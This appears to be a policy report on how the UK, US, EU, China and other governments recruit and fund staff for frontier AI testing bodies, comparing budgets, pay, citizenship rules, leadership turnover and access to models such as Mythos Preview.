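In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for leaving DeepMind. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate to take fewer risks. He also thought he would have more influence at AISI than on a lab's safety team, since very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice.

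He had a more personal reason too. Safety work inside a lab can also speed up AI development, and that tradeoff made him uncomfortable, though he thought it was often justified. Recruiting on those grounds requires people who have worked at labs and come to feel the same way, but they need not live nearby, and many work at labs in California.

Irving's essay ends with an invitation to apply, so it is partly recruitment material. His later account, *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving the institute in 2026, is more critical of his own reasoning. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed such research belonged inside the companies. He now calls that a mistake and blames his "AI lab blinders". The two accounts agree that he wanted to work on AI for a government, and he still thinks governments have a critical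 role.

Neither account gives living in London as a reason. Location may still have mattered, since people rarely list the city they already live in among the attractions of a job there. It did matter when he left, because he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons.

### Other explanations for the institute's growth

Political support came first and probably mattered most. Sunak secured £100 million before the institute existed. Its founding director, Ilott, had been Sunak's deputy principal private secretary, according to the official biography *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. An official with that background knows whom to call when a department blocks an appointment. The support continued after the governing party changed. Keir Starmer made Leung his AI adviser in 2025 while she continued to work at AISI, and Andy Burnham's government kept her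 on as vice-chair after she gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026.

Universities are another likely reason the UK could staff the institute. Gal and Summerfield came from Oxford and Krueger from Cambridge, and academics can often join a public body part-time while keeping their posts. Oxford and Cambridge would have been strong in machine learning without DeepMind, but the company has hired heavily from British universities and may have kept some researchers in the country, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the universities.

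The institute's link with the intelligence agencies brought in staff and let it offer them a subject that labs cannot. Transformer judged in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that Beaumont's appointment would strengthen the institute's ties with those agencies. For an engineer interested in cyber attacks, working with people who know what hostile states are doing may make up for some of the lost pay.

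People accept the pay because of a sense of mission. The mission appeals most to those who believe that advanced AI is dangerous and that a government can do something about it. Hogarth gave up potential investment gains as well as salary. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 towards $900 billion in 2026.

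The mission alone would not keep good researchers at AISI if they had nothing to test. AISI offers technical staff pre-release access to models from several competing companies, which no single lab can do, and priority access to public supercomputers. Access to the models depends on the companies' goodwill because AISI has no legal right to it, and in autumn 2026 AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days.

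The evidence suggests that Britain needed a prime minister's attention, fast funding and flexible rules to build the institute. DeepMind made one very good appointment easier and may have made many junior ones easier. A country with the same lab and ordinary civil service hiring would probably have recruited far fewer people. It is harder to judge whether Britain could have done as well without DeepMind, because it also had Oxford, Cambridge, GCHQ and a capital where foreigners want to live.

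### Evaluators around the institute

The institute also affects the labour market. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a group of organisations that has grown up around AISI and the 2023 Bletchley summit, including the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI and the companies Apollo Research and Faculty AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the sector with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy.

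The claim is somewhat overstated. The institute cannot have created the Centre for the Governance of AI or Faculty, which both existed years before it, though it may have given them more work and more reason to stay. The job figures come from a government study of AI assurance as a whole, which includes a lot of routine checking of business software, so only a small part of those 12,500 people can be testing frontier models.

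AISI helps the specialised part of the sector grow. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which companies, academics and other governments now use. Someone who uses Inspect can move between a London start-up and AISI, in either direction, without learning a new system. The institute's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams worldwide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure.

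A state can thus create some of the expertise it later hires. The institute attracts evaluators, who train others, and some of the people they train join the institute or a company that works with it. People also join from other governments. Transformer found at least two members of the EU's AI Office who moved to AISI in 2025, and one researcher who moved from AISI to the AI Office.

### Staff losses and the limits on hiring

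Senior people have left quickly. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years advising the technology department. Gal is no longer research director. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in 2026 after about a year, which makes de Zoete the third director in less than three years. When AISI advertised the job, it asked for a commitment of at least three years but said this was not a contractual term.

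The departures of Irving and Leung matter more for technical knowledge because they were the two leaders who had come straight from frontier labs. Irving is starting a nonprofit research organisation. Leung stepped back for personal reasons and is also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell, who both came from government, were writing as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

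Frontier labs do not appear to have taken many of these leaders. The clearest move to a lab was by Matt Clifford, who had never been on the institute's staff. He was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later the prime minister's AI adviser, and he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked how ministers would handle the conflict with his other public post. AISI may have lost more people to industry than the named cases suggest, because the press does not cover departures among ordinary researchers, whom a lab could most easily tempt with five times the salary.

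Several people who know the institute described staffing as a constraint in 2026. Irving appealed for experienced research directors to come and do his job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri called the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warned against overstretching them with new duties such as research funding. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that AISI's work had depended on voluntary cooperation from companies and on access to talent. It said the government must protect both, and that Britain would have to "constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier.

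The shortage seems worst among senior research leaders. Hundreds of people applied to the taskforce in its first weeks, and AISI has continued to add technical staff. But few researchers anywhere have led a large team at a frontier lab, and those who have can choose their employer. In June 2026 AISI advertised for a chief research officer to lead it jointly with the director. In October its jobs board had eight notices, at least four of them open-ended invitations to express interest, including one for research directors.

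## Do the countries with the most frontier labs have the strongest oversight bodies?

Hosting frontier labs is not enough to give a state strong oversight. The United States has the strongest group of labs but not the best-staffed testing body. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, has between a ninth and a sixth of the British institute's budget and has had no permanent director since July 2026. China, which has the second-strongest group of labs, requires companies to have AI services assessed before launch but publishes little about the results.

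### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain launched its own. Hosting frontier labs seemed to help the American institute at first. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements that year, and the American and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release.

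The institute's position weakened when the government changed in 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February and later joined Anthropic. That month Fortune (2025) quoted campaigners who feared that layoffs would severely damage the government's ability to study AI risks. *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025) reported that the institute was especially exposed because most of its staff were still on probation. By March it had escaped the cuts, which Axios attributed to pressure from Congress, the staff's technical skills and support from the technology industry. The labs may therefore have helped save the institute, a benefit of hosting them that is unrelated to recruitment.

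In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its purpose. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also requires it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A country with no AI industry to protect would have no reason to give its testers the job of resisting foreign regulation.

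The long title of that page is the centre's current name, which follows an executive order that directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order. Most of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

### Staff and budget

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the total closer to $15 million because it counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund. AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at The Star's exchange rate.

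The government does not seem to publish a headcount for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work, including CAISI. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so CAISI's budget of $10 million to $15 million would pay for about 29 to 43 people if none of it went to computing. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number, but CAISI probably has less than half as many technical staff as AISI.

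| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10–15 million | £66 million (about $89 million) |
| Staff | No official figure; perhaps 30–45 | About 200, over 100 of them technical |
| Pay for technical posts | About $144,000–$169,000 in the latest budget request | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Who can apply | US citizens only | People of almost any nationality, for technical posts |
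| Vacancies in autumn 2026 | None in any of its six teams | Eight notices |

CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, the city where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. No other government's testing body is better placed to recruit from them. But CAISI hires only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page, and many researchers at the American labs are foreign. CAISI therefore could not hire an Indian engineer from OpenAI, while AISI could hire one from DeepMind within weeks.

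The labs also drive up pay for the people CAISI wants to hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI staff also use. Yet the salaries in NIST's request are lower than AISI's top rate, even though CAISI has to recruit in the labs' home city. IFP notes that NIST can already legally pay senior scientists more than the normal federal maximum.

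The United States could easily afford a larger centre. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, about the cost of one F-35A fighter jet. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million. NIST requested $27 million for 2027, including money for 34 new posts, but it drew up the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in April.

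A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would require.

### The Burns case and the search for a director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. As the case for hosting predicts, an expert from a domestic lab was willing to take a government job, but he was out within days.

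Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Burns had lost the post four days into his tenure. He added that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In the milder account from Mitchell's sources, Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the department chose someone else. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

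The political explanation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the two were still in dispute. Mitchell also cited a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was using Mythos Preview at the time. If Burns lost the job because of hostility to Anthropic, the government was using the company's best model while turning away a former employee who could have tested it.

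A host government has contracts and disputes with its labs, and the labs' former staff can get caught up in them. Britain had no such dispute with OpenAI when it made Jade Leung the prime minister's AI adviser. Burns's case alone cannot show how common this problem is, but other lab researchers will have noticed it, and some may decide that a government job isn't worth the risk.

His replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Fall resigned in July. An official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out.

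Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. He also runs all of NIST, an agency of about 2,500 people. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that there was still none in November.

Raman may not direct the work. In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked CAISI officials to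 report informally to one of its offices. CAISI still formally answers to the director of NIST.

### How testing moved to the security agencies

CAISI did have access to models, which should be easier to get in a country that hosts the labs. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed over 40 evaluations. But access was uneven across the government. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's power grids and other essential systems, still could not use the American model Mythos weeks after its release.

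President Trump changed the arrangements with an executive order on 2 June. According to Budd (2026), the order told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. These officials also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order gave none of these tasks to the Commerce Department.

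A week later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross, supporting a role for the NSA but asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

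The pause was only partial. ABC News wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of releases includes assessments of several Chinese models since June, one produced jointly with AISI, and new draft guidance on testing. The assessments may have become narrower. Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan called for such research.

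The list contains no new report on an American model. CAISI had published few such reports before June either, and most of its 40 evaluations never became public. The order therefore reduced openness that was already limited. It also makes it harder to change the policy later, because a classified report, unlike an unclassified one that was withheld, must be declassified before evaluators can publish it.

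The state may have gained from the change. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, which limits how closely it can copy a real attack. The NSA can build more realistic tests using its secret knowledge of attackers and of weaknesses in American systems. Some secrecy is also sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers.

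The public can no longer check the results. Outside researchers cannot find out whether the NSA gave a model enough attempts, or whether officials played down a result that would embarrass an American company. The order's classified process covers only cyber abilities. Biological and chemical risks remain part of CAISI's work, and NIST still lists a team for them, but that team isn't hiring.

The White House finished a voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August. It had not disclosed the document, the measures or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was still secret five weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.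 The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported that only the participating companies would see the details. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. A few days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself, according to the AP.

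None of this gives CAISI any legal power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that no law sets out the centre's duties, and that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give it the authority to do its job. The American government does have power over its labs. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. The department and the White House hold that power and can use it whether or not CAISI has tested the model.

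### Who tests models in China

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. American testers have no power to impose such requirements on new AI services.

Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The company can run the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it. Many of the 31 risks concern illegal or politically unwelcome content, so assessors need to know the censorship rules but need little of the skill AISI uses to test whether a model can break into a network.

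State-backed research bodies do more of the work on dangerous abilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests that covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The laboratory also trains its own large models, so its researchers can gain tacit knowledge without working for a company, though training takes a lot of computing power and many people.

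Chinese companies and state bodies do work together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from CAICT, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory, as well as from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. It lists nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make several of China's strongest models. Its writers came from universities, the Beijing institute and the conference. Commenting on a report is a much weaker tie than taking a government job or giving the state an unreleased model, and the list is no evidence that company staff have done either.

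China's internet regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024, but not their test results. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks and found most relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and on checking that companies comply. That fits the American experience, in which creating an office was easier than staffing it. But the findings are of little use for judging how thoroughly anyone in China tests a particular model. Much of the public evidence on the hacking abilities of Chinese models comes from British and American testers.

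Chinese agencies, like the NSA, may know far more than they publish. Without staff numbers, budgets or detailed results, outsiders cannot rank China's overseers against AISI or CAISI. China's legal power to hold back a service is easier to confirm, but it did not come from having frontier labs. The country's internet regulator was controlling online content long before the first such lab existed there, and later extended that control to AI.

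### Is hosting enough?

The United States is a clear counterexample in civilian oversight. It has the most frontier labs, but its testing body is smaller than Britain's, pays less, and has no permanent leader or legal power of its own. The answer is less clear for the state as a whole, because the NSA has large technical resources and its AI testers could be better than AISI's. If they are, their skill probably comes more from decades of intelligence work than from the labs, although having the companies under American jurisdiction makes their models easier to obtain.

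A defender of hosting could argue, with some justification, that labs make good oversight easier but don't guarantee it, and that the United States has wasted an advantage. American labs gave CAISI models to test and probably helped it survive 2025, and one of their former researchers was ready to lead it. With AISI's budget and hiring rules, a centre in San Francisco might well have become the best in the world. But the labs' location didn't determine how much the government spent, whom it excluded or whether it kept Burns.

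## Can governments without a leading lab at home hire the experts they need?

The European Union's strongest AI developer, Mistral, is some way behind the leading labs. Yet the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has a safety unit of about 40 people, probably roughly as many as all of America's CAISI employs. So a government without a leading lab can evidently hire some of the experts it needs. But the AI Office has hired slowly, mostly because of the EU's own staffing rules.

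### How many people work at the AI Office

In May 2024 the European Commission planned an AI Office of 140 people, a size it took about two years to reach (Eunews, 2024, reported the plan). In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff that December, of whom about 30 worked on carrying out the AI Act. By September 2025 the office had over 125 staff and hoped to add 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer. In November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported plans for another 53 in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of parliament that the office had over 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is a net gain of about 15 people in nine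 months, far fewer than planned.

Many of these people do not oversee AI companies. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, some of which promote AI in robotics, health and other fields. Two units enforce the Act, one for regulation and compliance and the other for safety. Together they had 71 staff in late July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

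Two other staffing figures have caused confusion. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models, presumably the safety unit. Virkkunen had said in June that this unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) put it at about 40 in September. Vacancies or staff on loan could explain the small difference.

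*The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) gave the second figure, a total of about 165, in August. This appears to be the old total of 125 plus 40 people whom the European Commission had not yet hired. The Commission expects about 40 contract posts to open during 2027, but it may postpone or cancel them if the budget falls short. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports 38 extra staff, probably for the same posts. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore a little over 140 people, about half of them enforcing the Act. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, about 111 people will enforce the Act.

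No one has established how many people the office needs, but most outside estimates are higher. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Voss also asked for 200. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. For comparison, METR has 30 staff and a much narrower task. The two enforcement units have about a third of the 200 people the drafters and Voss wanted, and the new posts would bring them to just over half.

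### Whom it has hired

The AI Office has attracted some very good people. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AISI. Transformer chose these three as examples of success, so they may not be typical, but they show that people with sought-after experience will work for a government with no frontier lab at home.

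The office had more trouble filling its senior posts. The safety unit had no head for its first 18 months. In December 2025 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The post of Lead Scientific Adviser, who guides model testing, stayed empty even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable scientist. They also warned that other experts would be less willing to join an office without a respected scientist at the top. By their account, AISI had made recruiting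 people from frontier companies one of its performance targets, and within three months its staff had over 50 years of such experience between them, a total that ten people with five years each could reach.

The Commission opened the post to outsiders in November 2024 and closed applications that December. Dozens of people applied, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, so a lack of interest does not explain the delay that followed. About 20 months after applications closed, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, had the job. The EU found its senior scientist at a university, as Britain did when it chose its taskforce's first research director.

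The Commission also uses experts it doesn't employ. Its Scientific Panel has 60 members, who advise the AI Office and national authorities and can formally warn the office about a dangerous model. The office can also appoint them to evaluate a model. Members serve for 24 months, according to the University of Cambridge, which has three researchers on the panel. A Cambridge professor can therefore help the EU without moving to Brussels or taking a pay cut. But members must be independent of AI companies, which rules out anyone now working at a lab, and a part-time adviser can't replace a full-time engineer when a company gives testers only a few days with a new model.

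### Which obstacles come from lacking a lab?

The AI Office's recruitment problems fall under seven headings. A missing lab is clearly to blame for only one of them.

| Obstacle | Due to lacking a frontier lab? | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay | No | The European Parliament and national governments, which set the staff rules |
| One-year contracts | No | The Commission, within those rules |
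| Slow selection | No | The Commission |
| EU citizenship | No, but it does more harm without a lab | The Commission, by making exceptions |
| Balance between nationalities | No | The Commission and national governments |
| Location in Brussels | Partly | The Commission, by opening an office elsewhere |
| Few Europeans with frontier experience | Yes | Nobody quickly |

Job advertisements in 2025 offered pay of between $55,000 and $120,000. Gardhouse and colleagues found that base salaries for senior technical jobs ranged from $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and from $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. METR pays $200,000 to $340,000. The European offices of leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000, and much more once shares are included.

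EU staff pay little tax, so the gap between their take-home pay and AISI's is smaller than the gap in salaries. A British evaluator on $175,000 keeps about $108,000 after income tax and national insurance. But even with a generous allowance for tax, the AI Office pays far less than the companies because its pay scale allows few exceptions. A frontier lab in Brussels would not change that scale, and it would probably make hiring harder by offering the same engineers several times as much.

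The posts advertised for 2027 come with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. Someone leaving a permanent job in Munich would move to Brussels with only twelve months of work guaranteed. Short contracts may suit engineers whose knowledge dates quickly, but an office that relies on such contracts has to recruit constantly, so it needs to recruit quickly.

The AI Office recruits slowly. Candidates for its 2027 posts had to register in the EU's recruitment database and send a separate form by 8 September 2026. Whenever a post becomes free, the Commission will search the forms and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, without committing to offer anyone a job. The posts open at various times in 2027, so a successful applicant could wait from four months to well over a year. AISI has been able to hire much faster,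 according to Transformer.

The hiring delay drives candidates away and makes those who wait less useful. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some promising candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. An engineer who left a lab in September and started in Brussels the following June would have missed nine months of progress in the models.

The AI Office normally hires only EU citizens, which rules out most researchers at American labs and the British staff of Google DeepMind, the nearest frontier lab. CAISI has a similar rule, but many American citizens work at frontier labs. A citizenship rule therefore excludes a larger share of the people with the right experience when a government has no frontier lab at home.

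The rule has exceptions. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. Kroet reports that when critics objected, the Commission replied that EU institutions may employ foreigners under certain conditions. She withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from President Macron of France. The post would have given her a say in penalties for American technology companies, and a foreigner in a senior post at the AI Office could face the same objection. The objection would be weaker for an engineer who builds test software and has no say in fines.

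**National balance.** The Commission also tries to employ people from all 27 member states, a concern that national governments don't have. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was probably a political wish and not a fixed requirement. It matters more in a small team. Splitting 40 jobs evenly would leave only one or two for each country, so a manager might hesitate to hire a second excellent candidate from Germany.

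Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says many European AI specialists prefer London, Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona to Brussels. A frontier lab in Brussels would help the European Commission recruit, because the lab's staff could change employers without moving house. A government can also open offices where specialists already live. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, and the Commission already runs research centres in Spain and Italy. A testing team in Paris would be near Mistral, several universities and the French offices of American companies.

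Pal also said that there were very few AI experts with European nationality and that the most sought-after often moved to the United States for higher pay. The lack of a frontier lab does matter here, since some of them would presumably have stayed for a comparable job at home. But they are still European citizens, and the AI Office could hire them to come back. American labs also have offices in the EU, including in Dublin and Munich, though many of their staff there work in sales, law or policy.

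By September 2025, two AI Office employees were known to have left for AISI, for similar work at better pay. Two are too few to establish a trend, but their choice fits the view that the AI Office's terms of employment are a problem in themselves.

### How smaller institutes find staff

Comparable staff numbers for smaller countries are scarce, partly because their institutes often belong to larger organisations. Singapore placed its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea placed its own in a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Japan's is part of a public agency that promotes information technology. Such institutes can start work with scientists and managers already employed by the parent organisation. Universities also routinely hire foreigners and share professors with other employers, so they may avoid some of the problems found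 in Brussels.

An institute that relies on academics should be good at designing experiments and interpreting scores, but it may struggle to find engineers who can get a new model to perform at its best. It may also have little influence over ministers.

In November 2024 the Canadian government promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, roughly a twelfth of AISI's funding. Part of the money pays for research by academics, who do not have to become civil servants. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute in November 2025. The Australian public service normally requires citizenship, but agency heads can waive the requirement to hire foreign engineers.

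The clearest staff figure comes from Germany, where a draft law from September 2025 proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time posts for the national body that will enforce the AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. That is more than the 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units, but the German body will mostly supervise AI products, help companies comply and run a scheme in which they can test systems under supervision. The AI Office remains responsible for frontier models. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that Brussels and the member states are competing for the same few specialists. Germany's posts may therefore make the AI Office's shortage worse.

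### Do Cohere and Mistral help Canada and France?

France's and Canada's best-known AI companies, Mistral and Cohere, seem to have contributed little to their countries' AI institutes. France created its institute in January 2025 by linking existing state bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and Inria, the national computer science institute, which are both much older than Mistral. Canada chose two academics, a law professor from Montreal and a computer scientist from Toronto, as the first directors of its institute's research programme. Canadian universities were leaders in machine learning long before Cohere, which grew out of that research community.

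A company behind the frontier can still train experts a government needs. Mistral's engineers have trained and released large models, which should help them judge another developer's safety argument, even if they have never worked with a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. They would know less than a frontier lab's engineers about how to elicit such a model's strongest abilities, and the gap would be wider at Cohere, whose best model scores far lower.

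Mistral may be more useful to the EU as a whole than to France. In its notice for the 2027 posts, the Commission asks for experience in large-scale pre-training, which few employers in the EU can provide. Many of Mistral's staff are presumably EU citizens, and Paris is less than an hour and a half from Brussels by train. None of the three recruits Transformer named came from Mistral, but three is too few to prove much.

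### What a government can change

The cheapest way to improve hiring would be to shorten the selection process, which would need no new money and no frontier lab. The AI Office could test and interview candidates before posts become free, then make an offer within days of a vacancy. Britain's class approvals, which let AISI fill some posts without a full competition, are a precedent.

Higher pay would cost less than the gap in salaries suggests. Raising the top AI Office salary to AISI's level would cost $66,000 a year. Giving the same raise to all 71 people in the enforcement units would cost about $4.7 million before pensions, or roughly 9 percent of the office's funding, which Transformer puts at $55 million (€46.5 million). Limiting the raise to technical specialists would cost less. The obstacle is political, because other EU staff would ask why they should not get the same. One solution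 would be a separate allowance like AISI's, but the European Parliament and national governments would probably have to change the staff rules first. This would be easier for a single country, which needs the agreement of only one parliament.

Governments could best make up for the lack of a leading lab by opening technical posts to foreigners. The AI Office could then recruit from DeepMind's British staff and from the many Indian, Chinese and American researchers at labs elsewhere. Some work would still require security clearance, and governments may reasonably reserve decisions about fines for their own citizens, but many testing jobs involve neither.

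These changes would not create a large local supply of people who have recently worked at the frontier. A government without a lab would still have to persuade most of them to move, and some would refuse at any salary a ministry could pay. But AISI also recruited from abroad, even though it had a frontier lab in the same city. The AI Office does not yet know how many such people it could attract, because its rules bar most of them from applying.

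## Does a developer's home country decide who may test its models?

The US government can keep foreign testers away from an American model. In 2026 it did so once with a legal order and once, apparently, just by asking. Britain's AISI lost early access to some new models this way, although its staff were as skilled as a month earlier. But US permission does not oblige a company to share a model, and in the spring Anthropic and OpenAI treated Europe differently without any known instruction from their government.

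### Europe waits for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company offered the model only to selected organisations. AISI tested it, but EU bodies could not get access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. She said her office's analysis had found that the model had significant capabilities, but without the model that analysis must have relied on what others had published.

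European politicians put pressure on Anthropic. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, asked the European Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited the company to a public hearing, but it declined because of short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

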